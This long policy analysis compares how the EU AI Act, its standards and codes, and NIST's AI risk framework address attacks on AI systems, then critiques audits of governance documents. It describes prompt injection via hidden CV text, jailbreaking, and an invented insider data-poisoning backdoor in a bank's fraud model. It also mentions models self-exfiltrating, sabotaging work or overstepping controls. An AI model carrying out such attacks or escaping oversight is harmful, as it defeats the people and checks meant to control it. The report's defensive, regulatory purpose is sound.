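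The omission may do little damage in practice. Article 17 requires procedures for managing data and controlling quality. In a later brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Commission's Joint Research Centre expects cybersecurity standards to define "technical and organisational measures". But a provider who wanted to do the minimum could point to the statute, which has more legal force than a brief.

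"Model flaws" is the vaguest item on the list, and the Act does not define it. The other four items are attacks, whereas a flaw is a weakness that exists whether or not anyone exploits it. Every model that an adversarial example can fool has a flaw in some sense. The phrase would require providers to deal with almost any imperfection if read broadly, and would add nothing to the other four items if read narrowly.

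### Whether a customer can be an attacker

"Unauthorised third parties" describes outsiders well enough, but its meaning is less clear for people who have permission to use a system or work on it. Three people might interfere with the recruitment system.

The applicant who hides text in a CV belongs to neither the provider nor the employer. The employer invited a CV but not instructions to its software, so the applicant fits the wording fairly well.

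A recruiter with a login might coax the same system into ranking candidates by age, which its developer trained it to refuse to do. Because the recruiter is authorised and works for the organisation that deployed the system, a narrow reading of paragraph 5 does not require the system to resist the attempt.

An engineer at the provider could poison the training data. The Act lists data poisoning among the attacks it covers, but the engineer would have authorised access to the data and would hardly be a third party.

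One way to include the recruiter and the engineer is to say that authorisation ends where permission ends, as some computer crime laws do for people who exceed their access. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) takes a similarly broad view, describing robustness under Article 15 as a system continuing to work when "users or third parties" deliberately try to get round its safeguards.

The recitals, which explain a law's purpose without creating duties, tend to support the narrow reading. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the two most relevant. Recital 76 describes cybersecurity as protection against "malicious third parties", and recital 77 also refers to unauthorised third parties. When legislators amended the Act in 2026, they added a recital that lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks it addresses, but it does not mention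 users either.

Article 9 closes part of the gap. Providers must assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Attempts to jailbreak a language model are now predictable. *Regulating AI Agents* treats this duty as a partial substitute, particularly for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools and fit Article 15's list of attacks poorly. The protection is still weaker, because Article 9 requires providers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and providers are the first to judge what is acceptable.

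### How much more the Act has on accountability

Article 15 is the last of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The articles before and after it, reproduced in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), set out who must assess, record, explain, supervise and report. They apply to the recruitment system as follows.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Use against the doctored CV |
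|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life and test against measures set in advance | Good, if the provider thinks of hostile applicants |
| 10 | Provider | Check training data for quality, gaps and bias | Little |
| 11 | Provider | Keep a technical file, including the cybersecurity measures | Records the defence, if there is one |
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging | Helps investigators afterwards |
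| 13 | Provider | Give instructions, including tested levels of robustness and cybersecurity | Can warn the employer |
| 14 | Provider | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Limited, because the recruiter can't see the text |
| 17 | Provider | Run a quality management system with an accountability framework | Indirect |
| 26 | Employer | Follow instructions, assign competent supervisors, monitor, keep logs for at least six months | Helps if someone looks for attacks |
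| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Probably none |

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts 16 separate requirements in Article 13 on transparency and 12 in Article 14 on human oversight, compared with eight in Article 15. Fewer than eight are about attack, because some concern accuracy and feedback loops. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) finds at least 20 duties in the Act that concern security, safety or robustness. It cites paragraph 5 of Article 15 as the explicit requirement for protection from adversarial attacks, and links other duties to attacks only through their consequences.

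Counting requirements has limits, because one firm duty to withstand attack could matter more than a dozen on paperwork. In the 2026 count, Article 15 also covered the widest range of AI-specific risks. The accountability duties also help somewhat against attackers. Logs can reveal failed attempts, and a provider who must publish the tested level of cybersecurity has a reason to test it. The imbalance remains, however, because none of these duties is meant to counter attackers, and most help against the doctored CV only if somebody has already thought of hostile applicants. Article 17 lists 13 elements of a quality management system, from design control to the accountability framework, but does not name cybersecurity as one of them.

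Reporting is the Act's weakest point on deliberate manipulation. Article 73 requires providers to report a "serious incident", which means death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. They normally have up to 15 days, and less for the gravest cases. An unqualified applicant who gets an interview by hiding text in an application has probably not caused a serious incident, so the provider needn't tell the authorities, even if the same trick would work on every other employer that uses the system.

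The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on software and connected devices, deals with this better. Since September 2026, manufacturers it covers have had to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, even if no serious harm has occurred.

Conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a system meets the requirements, also has limits. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider carries it out alone, though some biometric systems and regulated products need an outside body. Authorities can demand the documents later. The maximum fine is the same for breaching either half of Article 15. For a large company, it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

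Some obvious targets for fraud are outside Article 15. The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes biometric checks that only confirm that people are who they say they are, which is broadly what ID.me was doing when people in masks tried to fool it. The list also doesn't mention software that reads cheques. Companies using these systems may need strong protection against attack for business reasons or because of banking law, but Article 15 doesn't require it.

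### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These rules have applied since August 2025, though providers of older models have longer to comply, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

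Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to carry out and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Paragraph 1(d), which Nolte and colleagues examine alongside Article 15, also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 15 treats robustness to errors and cybersecurity as separate requirements, but Article 55 includes only the cybersecurity requirement.

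Recital 115, which explains this duty, doesn't separate error from attack either. It puts accidental leaks of a model in the same sentence as cyberattacks and theft. It also includes the circumvention of safety measures, which is typically done by a paying customer. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that rules for models focus on protecting the model itself, for instance from theft, while rules for finished systems focus on whether they can withstand manipulation.

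The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission. Its chapter on safety and security requires each company that signs to set a "security goal" stating which attackers its defences should stop. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any others the company expects. The goal is in effect a threat model, and Article 15 contains nothing similar.

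To guard against insiders, the Code requires companies to run background checks on people who could get at unreleased model weights. Companies must also guard against a model that copies itself out of their systems or sabotages their work, so the Code treats the AI system as a possible adversary. The safety section requires safeguards strong enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, from customers who misuse the model. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days.

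The Code's minimum list of threat actors doesn't include state-backed hackers, although they are among the most likely to steal a leading model. A company may well count them under "other expected threat actors", but the company decides whether to do so. The security commitment also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but each new release of a strong open model can reduce what the Code requires of other companies.

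Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Complying with it does not create a legal presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms, although providers may rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. Even so, the Code specifies who the attacker is more fully than the rules for high-risk systems do. Its drafters could build on the policies that companies had already been writing on theft and misuse.

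### What the technical standards add

The Act leaves much of the detail of Article 15 to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows that standard can presume that its system complies with the Act's requirements that the standard covers. The Joint Research Centre stresses that guidance and recommendations alone can't support this presumption. A standard has to contain requirements precise enough to verify.

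The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards on ten subjects. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, alongside drafts on quality management, risk management, bias and logging. Attack is one subject among several in the standards, as it is in the Act itself.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the text of prEN 18282, went out for public comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule. The text can still change before publication, which is planned for January 2027.

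The draft is much more detailed than paragraph 5. A provider first describes where and how the system will operate, and what in it needs protection. The provider then identifies vulnerabilities, the threats that could exploit them, and the resulting risks. For each of the five items in the Act's list, the draft has separate sets of measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. It also adds a clause on threats to generative AI, including large language models, which the Act's list does not mention.

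Its chapter on testing covers poisoning, confidentiality attacks and red-team exercises. One clause concerns how much the attacker is assumed to know. This matters because a system can withstand attackers who don't know it well and still fail against someone who has studied a copy of the model. Another covers acceptance criteria, meaning what counts as a pass.

The draft also fills part of the gap on organisational measures. Its scope includes "organizational and technical solutions", so CEN-CENELEC did not limit itself to the narrower wording of paragraph 5. But the annex that recommends organisational controls, such as including AI in a company's existing security management, is informative, the standards term for optional.

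The draft changes less for authorised users. Its definition of cybersecurity comes from recital 76 and so refers to malicious third parties, though its introduction also mentions foreseeable misuse. A test team that follows the definition closely could leave out misuse by authorised users, such as the recruiter with a login.

CEN-CENELEC acknowledge that their draft "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". The draft also allows a provider to use alternatives when a technique is not reasonably attainable, with a justification in the technical file. Both concessions are reasonable given how quickly attacks change. But they also bring back a reliance on accountability, because where the defence falls short, the assessor has to rely on the provider's written reasons and must know enough about attacks to judge whether those reasons are sound or merely convenient.

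A different standard, EN 304 223, is already available. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, completed it at the end of 2025, building on a voluntary code from the British government. The standard sets out 13 principles for securing AI during design, development, deployment, maintenance and the end of a system's life. It divides the work between developers, operators and those who look after the data, and includes staff training and an assessment of threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

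ETSI wrote its standard outside the Commission's request for AI Act standards, so following it does not bring the presumption of conformity. That may not matter much to a provider who wants to secure a system now, since there is no engineering reason to wait for prEN 18282. A lawyer would probably advise waiting for prEN 18282 before claiming compliance with Article 15.

### The delay and the new ban

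The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus in July 2026, and it came into force later that month. This set of amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start in August 2026. Legislators delayed them mainly because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 55, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
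| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 15, listed uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The delay covers the duties on risk management, logging, oversight and quality management as well as those on security, so it doesn't favour accountability over security. But attacks continue in the meantime, and the treatment of older systems makes the problem worse. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling further units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly.

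The exemption is a tolerable compromise for accidents, but a system's resistance to attack tends to decline as people publish new methods. It also gives a provider a reason to avoid the redesign that would fix a weakness, because a significant change would bring all the duties into force. Whether a security update counts as significant will depend on how much of the design it alters.

The European Parliament and Council also linked the AI Act to the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. This spares providers duplicate work, but assessments could focus on general software security and neglect attacks specific to AI. Recital 77 addresses this risk by stating that the assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A system counts as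 compliant only to the extent that the provider's formal declaration covers the Article 15 requirements, so the arrangement is sound if assessors read that declaration carefully.

The Omnibus goes further in addressing misuse by users. Its new ban covers AI systems intended to create realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems not intended for this if such output is reasonably foreseeable, users can reproduce it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. Under the accompanying recital, safeguards must take account of foreseeable attempts to get round them.

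The adversary in this rule is therefore the customer who misuses the system, and the rule applies to any AI system, high-risk or not. It also comes closer to requiring a result than paragraph 5 does. According to the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. There is no figure for "sufficiently", so regulators and courts will have to decide how many successful jailbreaks are too many.

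Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report, which addresses attackers who return with a variation on an earlier attack. What counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can block a new trick for every user at once, but it cannot block it in copies that people have already downloaded.

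## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its separate security guidance

The EU AI Act covers error and attack in adjacent paragraphs of one article, while in the United States, NIST mostly covers them in separate publications. Its AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, is a general guide to managing AI risks and contains little about attackers. Most of NIST's material on attacks against AI is in a later technical catalogue and several later sets of security guidance.

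The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Tabassi, 2023) is voluntary, because NIST writes standards and does not regulate companies. It is also described in the text as "use-case agnostic", so a hospital, a bank and a toy maker should all be able to use it. According to NIST's web page for the project, *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency spent 18 months on the text and worked with more than 240 organisations. Both facts help explain why the wording is so general.

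### Seven characteristics and four functions

The framework describes trustworthy AI through seven characteristics, which NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines. Four of them are validity and reliability, explainability, privacy, and fairness. The other three matter more for comparing accidents with attacks:

- *Safe.* A safe system does not, "under defined conditions", endanger life, health, property or the environment.
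- *Secure and resilient.* A resilient system can "withstand unexpected adverse events". A secure one stays confidential, intact and available because it has "protection mechanisms that prevent unauthorized access and use". Security also includes "protocols to avoid, protect against, respond to, or recover from attacks".
- *Accountable and transparent.* NIST does not define accountability, except to state that it "presupposes transparency". Transparency is "the extent to which information about an AI system and its outputs" reaches the people who deal with it.

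The framework's two paragraphs on security name adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data. They also refer readers to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and to its older, similarly named Risk Management Framework for information systems.

NIST covers robustness separately, under "valid and reliable", and treats it as another word for generalisability, the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The explanation covers unexpected settings and uses but does not mention attackers. Only the security paragraphs connect robustness with "adversarial use", by relating both to resilience. NIST's catalogue of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, cites the framework for the term but uses it to mean withstanding attacks. The word is therefore as ambiguous in NIST's publications as it is in the EU AI Act.

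NIST's diagram of the seven characteristics puts accountability and transparency in a tall box beside the others because these two relate to all the rest, while security and resilience share an ordinary box.

The practical part of the framework has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies, responsibilities and culture for dealing with risk. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, where it will operate and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and tracks those risks, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them and responds to incidents. Govern supports the other three functions, and most users would start with it and then move to Map.

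### What the 72 subcategories cover

Each function is divided into categories and then into subcategories, which are short statements of what an organisation should have in place. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists 72 subcategories. The table below sorts them by their wording. The documentation column counts those that call for something to be recorded, and the next column counts those that assign responsibilities or arrange human oversight. Three do both, so the totals for "either" are lower than the sum of the two columns.

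| Function | Subcategories | Documentation | Roles or oversight | Either | Names security | Mentions attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Map | 18 | 15 | 2 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Measure | 22 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Manage | 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 37 | 8 | 42 | 1 | 0 |

So 42 of the 72 subcategories, or 58%, concern documentation, roles or oversight. One names security, and none mentions an attack or an attacker.

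The 58% figure is somewhat too high as a measure of the emphasis on paperwork, because NIST often added "documented" to the end of a technical task. The 37 subcategories on documentation even include the one on security, Measure 2.7. Privacy, fairness and environmental impact also get only one subcategory each under Measure. Several general subcategories would help against an attacker too, such as those on monitoring pre-trained models and on switching off a system that misbehaves.

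The wording of the security subcategory is a bigger problem than the count. Under Measure 2.6, on safety, an organisation should demonstrate that its system is safe and that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance. Under Measure 2.7, it need only evaluate and document the system's security and resilience, not show that they are adequate. It could therefore satisfy Measure 2.7 by recording that the system had failed. It would still have to decide under Manage whether to go ahead, but it would have no stated level of security to compare the result with.

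### A fraud model with poisoned training data

The bank, the people and the figures in this case are invented.

A bank retrains its fraud-detection model every month on two million past transfers that its analysts have labelled as fraudulent or genuine. One analyst is working with a fraud ring, which makes 300 small fraudulent transfers with the same unusual payment reference. The analyst labels them all genuine, and the model learns that this reference is a sign of a genuine payment.

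The result is a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. Here the analyst and the ring together control the training records, and the ring controls the later transfers.

Before releasing each new version, the bank tests it on a set of past transfers that includes 1,000 frauds. The poisoned model catches 950 of them, the same as a clean one, because none of the test transfers has the special reference. The ring then makes 20 larger transfers a month with the reference, and the model lets them all through. If the bank otherwise sees 1,000 frauds a month, its real detection rate falls from 95% to about 93%, which staff could easily mistake for normal variation.

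Under **Govern**, the bank should document who is responsible for the model, train its staff, list the model in an inventory and have senior executives take responsibility for the risks. These measures would help a later investigation. The bank should also have policies for third-party data, but these would not cover the analyst, who is an employee. No subcategory deals with whether one person should be able to label a transfer without a second check.

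For that, the bank needs NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a general catalogue that covers "hostile attacks" as well as "human errors". Its controls include screening staff and separating duties so that nobody can complete a sensitive task alone.

Under the Map function, the bank should record the model's purpose, its users, its setting and how it selected the training data, including whether the data are representative. The 300 false labels make up 0.015% of the records and would hardly affect the judgement of whether the data are representative. The bank should also estimate the likelihood of each possible harm from expected use, past experience, incident reports and similar evidence. A thoughtful team might consider the risk of a dishonest analyst here, but no subcategory calls for a threat model.

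This omission carries over to the next function, Measure, because Measure 2.7 covers security and resilience "as identified in the map function". If nobody considers insiders under Map, the people doing the security evaluation have no reason to look for them.

**Measure.** The bank should show that the model performs well in conditions similar to those in which it will operate. Its test set meets that expectation, which is why the backdoor stays hidden. A more useful subcategory calls for regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who did not build the system. An assessor who suspected poisoning could train a second model without one analyst's labels, run both models on live transfers and study the cases where their outputs differ. The framework doesn't describe this test, so the assessor would have to think of it.

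**Manage.** If customers complain and investigators notice the payment reference, the bank should already have a way to switch off the model, respond to a risk it had not foreseen and inform the people affected. But the standard repair, retraining the model, would recreate the backdoor if the bank used the same data, so the bank first has to find every record the analyst handled.

In its discussion of transparency, NIST recommends recording where training data came from and linking a system's decisions to the parts of the data behind them. This accountability measure would help the bank a great deal, because investigators could trace a missed fraud back to the 300 labels and the person who entered them. The records would probably not have prevented the attack, though, because they would have correctly shown that the labels came from an authorised analyst.

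A national bank in the United States also has a supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose framework for examiners, OCC (2026), covers AI in fraud detection. Cybersecurity is one of its 16 components, and others cover data governance, testing and independent challenge. An online shop with a similar fraud model could follow NIST's framework just as closely without an examiner ever asking about its analysts.

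### Where NIST put the adversary

In a 2023 appendix to the framework on how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software, NIST acknowledged that the security guidance it was referring people to did not fully cover evasion, model extraction and other attacks on machine learning. It has been filling those gaps since.

The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. One of the 12 risks it describes is information security, which includes prompt injection and data poisoning. This is the closest NIST has come to addressing attacks within the framework, although the profile covers only generative AI.

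The main work on attackers is the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, whose current final edition appeared in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which the attack takes place. An attacker with full knowledge of a system makes a "white-box" attack, and one who can only send queries and see the answers makes a "black-box" attack. Testers use white-box attacks to test a system against the worst case. The categories in this taxonomy are the elements of a threat model, and the bank could have used them under Map.

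In November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition, with comments open until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes it as focused on AI agents, with a separate index of attacks on them. The draft uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the 2025 edition used "AI". This is mostly a change in vocabulary, which NIST has made across its recent publications.

Two other NIST projects apply this knowledge to ordinary security practice. The first is a set of control overlays, which adapt NIST's general catalogue of controls to a particular technology. A concept paper of August 2025 proposed overlays for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The bank would naturally look to the one for predictive models. The second project is a Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI, which NIST released as a preliminary draft in December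 2025. Its three parts cover securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first part is about attacks on AI itself. Organisations that adopted the 2023 framework on release waited more than two and a half years for even a draft of either.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has focused on AI agents. In January 2026, it asked companies and researchers for information on securing them. The center, which has since changed its name, then worked with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for cases where agents overstep their controls without instruction from an operator or an attacker.

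| Publication | Date and form | What it covers on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Final, January 2023; revision in progress | Two paragraphs on security and one subcategory |
| Generative AI Profile | Final, July 2024 | Information security, as one of 12 risks |
| Adversarial machine learning taxonomy | Final, March 2025; draft of next edition, November 2026 | Types of attack, defences and their limits |
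| Control overlays for AI systems | Concept paper, August 2025 | Security controls for five uses of AI |
| Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Attacks on AI and attacks using AI |
| Agent security work | Request for information, January 2026; voluntary practices, October 2026 | Securing agents; agents that overstep their controls |

NIST is also revising the framework itself, but the 2023 text remains in use in the meantime. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated in September 2026, lists a concept note for another profile, this one on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

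### What the taxonomy reports about defences

A bank that turned from the framework to the taxonomy for a solution would find only part of one. Vassilev and colleagues explain that modern cryptographic methods often come with a proof of security under stated conditions, but widely used machine learning methods don't. Developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may show that they don't.

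Defences against evasion have a poor record. Two researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another group later defeated 13 defences by designing an attack for each, much as Nasr and colleagues did with language models. Detecting an adversarial example has proved as hard as classifying it correctly.

Three kinds of defence against evasion have held up, and each has a cost:

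- *Adversarial training* adds adversarial examples, correctly labelled, to the training data. It is expensive and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.
- *Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. It gives a mathematical guarantee, but typically only for some inputs and for changes below a certain size.
- *Formal verification* proves that a network's answer cannot change within set limits. Its computing cost is high, and it does not yet scale to the largest models.

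Poisoning attacks vary more in how hard they are to counter. An attack that ruins a model's overall performance is usually easy to notice because its measured accuracy drops. Attacks on a small number of chosen cases are much harder to stop. One early defence removes any training record that lowers the model's accuracy, but it would probably have kept the analyst's 300 records because they barely affect accuracy on normal transfers. Vassilev and colleagues recommend access controls, data checks and records of where data came from. They also cite theoretical work on backdoors that nobody could detect in a finished model, and add that preventing insider threats will matter more if such backdoors prove practical.

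For language models, they cite a result showing that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, a prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. Other research has shown that a second model cannot filter out every forbidden output. In June, NIST (2026) announced a related proof, which extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as a reason to monitor and update systems continuously.

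Vassilev and colleagues still consider testing before release worthwhile, since it can close off many routes of attack and make an attack require more resources than most attackers will commit. They also point out that making a system more resistant to attack can make it less accurate or fair, and that there is usually no mathematically best balance, so somebody in the organisation has to choose one.

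### A division of labour with a missing step

Keeping the two subjects in separate documents is reasonable because a chief risk officer and a security engineer need different things, and a framework that listed every attack would soon be out of date. NIST published earlier editions of the taxonomy in 2024 and 2025 and has now drafted another, while the framework has not changed since 2023. Readers can also find references to security guidance in the framework. This division is sensible for a large bank with a security department.

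It works less well when an organisation has to decide how much risk to accept. Vassilev and colleagues write that their taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should make decisions given the attacks and the limits of the defences. They don't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application. The framework also leaves this decision to each organisation, which should set and record its own tolerance. Both positions are defensible, but neither document helps the bank decide how much resistance to a dishonest analyst is enough.

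A smaller organisation may not reach that question. It could work through all 72 subcategories in good faith without opening the taxonomy, and never consider who might want its system to fail. Qi and colleagues' history of medical device rules suggests that this is a realistic worry. The separation leaves a gap for such an organisation, even though NIST has published most of the missing material elsewhere.

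NIST could fix this with two short changes. It could add a subcategory to Map that calls for a threat model that includes insiders, and it could reword Measure 2.7 to match Measure 2.6, so that an organisation has to show that its remaining security risk is within its tolerance. Both changes would fit the revision now under way and would not require moving the taxonomy into the framework.

NIST has already brought accidents and attacks together in one area, incident management. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The planned follow-up includes revising the agency's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying how developers, deployers and users should share responsibility.

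## What counts and audits of the documents found

Since 2019, several groups of researchers have tried to measure what AI governance documents emphasise. Some counted how many documents mention a theme, and others looked for weaknesses in the text line by line. In the early counts, accountability appeared as often as security or somewhat more often. American federal documents mention attacks on AI more than any other risk, according to a 2026 count, though usually only briefly. The audit that deals most directly with security contains arithmetical errors that make its headline figures unusable.

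### Counts of the first AI principles

Companies, governments and professional bodies published many documents setting out AI principles in the late 2010s. For *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena collected 84 such documents, 88% of them released after 2016. They labelled the ideas in each text with short codes and grouped the codes under 11 principles.

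One of these principles was responsibility, which included accountability, liability and "acting with integrity". It appeared in 60 of the 84 documents. Security came under non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm, along with safety, precaution, prevention and people's bodily or mental integrity. Non-maleficence also appeared in 60 documents.

The tie is weak evidence of how much attention attacks received, because a document that only asked for AI not to injure people counted the same as one that dealt with hackers. An unknown number of the 60 documents therefore contain nothing on security. Jobin and colleagues report that harm in the documents mostly meant discrimination, loss of privacy or physical injury. They cite six documents on cyberwarfare and malicious hacking but describe both activities as misuse, which could mean using AI to attack others rather than attacking the AI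 itself.

The 60 documents counted as mentioning responsibility or accountability rarely defined either term, and they disagreed about who should be responsible. Some named developers, while others named designers, institutions or the whole industry. The count therefore doesn't show how many documents established who would answer for a failure.

Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They found accountability in 97% and "safety and security" in 81%. They defined a safe system as one that performs as intended and a secure system as one that resists interference by unauthorised people, but the 81% covers documents that included either. The accountability theme was also easier to satisfy because it contained ten principles, including impact assessments, audits, rights of appeal and environmental responsibility,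 while safety and security contained four. That difference may explain some of the gap between 97% and 81%.

A third count, by Thilo Hagendorff, covered 22 major guidelines. According to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, 77% included accountability and 73% included safety and cybersecurity, a difference of one document. Hagendorff also found that only one of the 22 had any notes on technical application, and those were limited.

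| Sample | Accountability or responsibility | Theme that includes security | Other contents of that theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 documents, 2019 | 60 (71%) | 60 (71%) | Safety, harm, precaution, bodily and mental integrity |
| 22 guidelines, Hagendorff | 17 (77%) | 16 (73%) | Safety |
| 36 documents, 2020 | 35 (97%) | 29 (81%) | Safety, predictability |

These counts are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and frontier companies' safety policies. Their samples also overlap, so they aren't three independent confirmations. *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of AI ethics documents since the early 2010s at several hundred, far more than any of the three samples.

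Another problem is that the count gave all 84 documents equal weight, so *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report about attackers, counted as much as Deutsche Telekom's AI guidelines.

### The 2025 audit of three frameworks

Reading the documents line by line should work better than counting, because a reader can tell a passing mention from a usable instruction. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes such an audit, carried out between May 2023 and May 2024. It covered the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, and ALTAI, a self-assessment checklist based on the EU expert group's ethics guidelines.

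Five researchers read the documents independently and noted every "security concern", meaning a recommendation or policy that, if an organisation followed it as written, could weaken security and potentially lead to unauthorised access or the exposure of sensitive data. They then compared notes, sorted the concerns by cause, and rated the probability and severity of each using a risk matrix adapted from the US Army. Their agreement was high, between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

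Four industry experts then checked a subset of the concerns, chosen semi-randomly with priority for the most serious. The researchers kept a concern only if at least three of the four experts supported it, and they dropped 12 after this review. The experts spent an average of about an hour each, so the original five readers did most of the checking.

The audit reports 136 concerns. Its sections on each document give 78 for the NIST framework, 30 for the British toolkit and 28 for ALTAI, the European checklist. The main results table swaps the NIST and ALTAI figures, so a reader who relied on it would conclude that ALTAI was by far the worst of the three.

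More seriously, the audit's headline percentages are quite different from those calculated from its published counts with the swapped rows corrected. These percentages measure the "compliance-security gap", which is the share of a document's concerns rated high or extremely high.

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Gap by the audit's formula | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
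| British toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69%, or 56% in the discussion |

The published percentages rank the British toolkit as clearly the worst. By the audit's own formula, the three documents are almost identical.

Even if the percentage were correct, it would not show that NIST leaves 69% of identified risks "unaddressed", as the summary claims. The formula gives the share of the researchers' complaints that they considered serious, so a framework with one serious flaw and no others would score 100%. Because the formula leaves out the risks that the document handles well, it can't show what proportion of all risks the document covers.

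Two other measures fail for similar reasons. The audit compares documents by their average "root cause vulnerability score", where each cause's score is its share of the total risk. These shares always add up to 1, so the average depends only on the number of causes. The NIST and British documents had concerns under four causes and averaged 0.25. ALTAI had concerns under three and averaged 0.33, which the audit treats as a sign of greater vulnerability. A later passage gives ALTAI a score of 8.50 for one cause, but a share cannot exceed 1.

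The "attack vector potential index" is supposed to measure exposure to attack, and ALTAI again scores worst, at 0.51 against 0.29 for NIST and 0.30 for the British toolkit. Squaring each cause's share of a document's concerns and adding the results reproduces all three figures. So the index measures how concentrated the concerns are, and it does not depend on whether an attacker could exploit them. ALTAI scored highest because 19 of its 28 concerns had one cause, "under-defined processes".

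Many of the concerns have little to do with attackers. Of the five real cases the audit uses to illustrate its ALTAI findings, only one is an attack: research on images crafted to fool content filters. The others are the algorithm that predicted British school grades in 2020, IBM's Watson for Oncology, Amazon's biased recruiting tool, and an American healthcare algorithm that favoured some racial groups. The definition of a security concern may also exclude some real attacks, since the fraudster's altered cheque in the earlier bank example involves neither unauthorised access nor a data leak.

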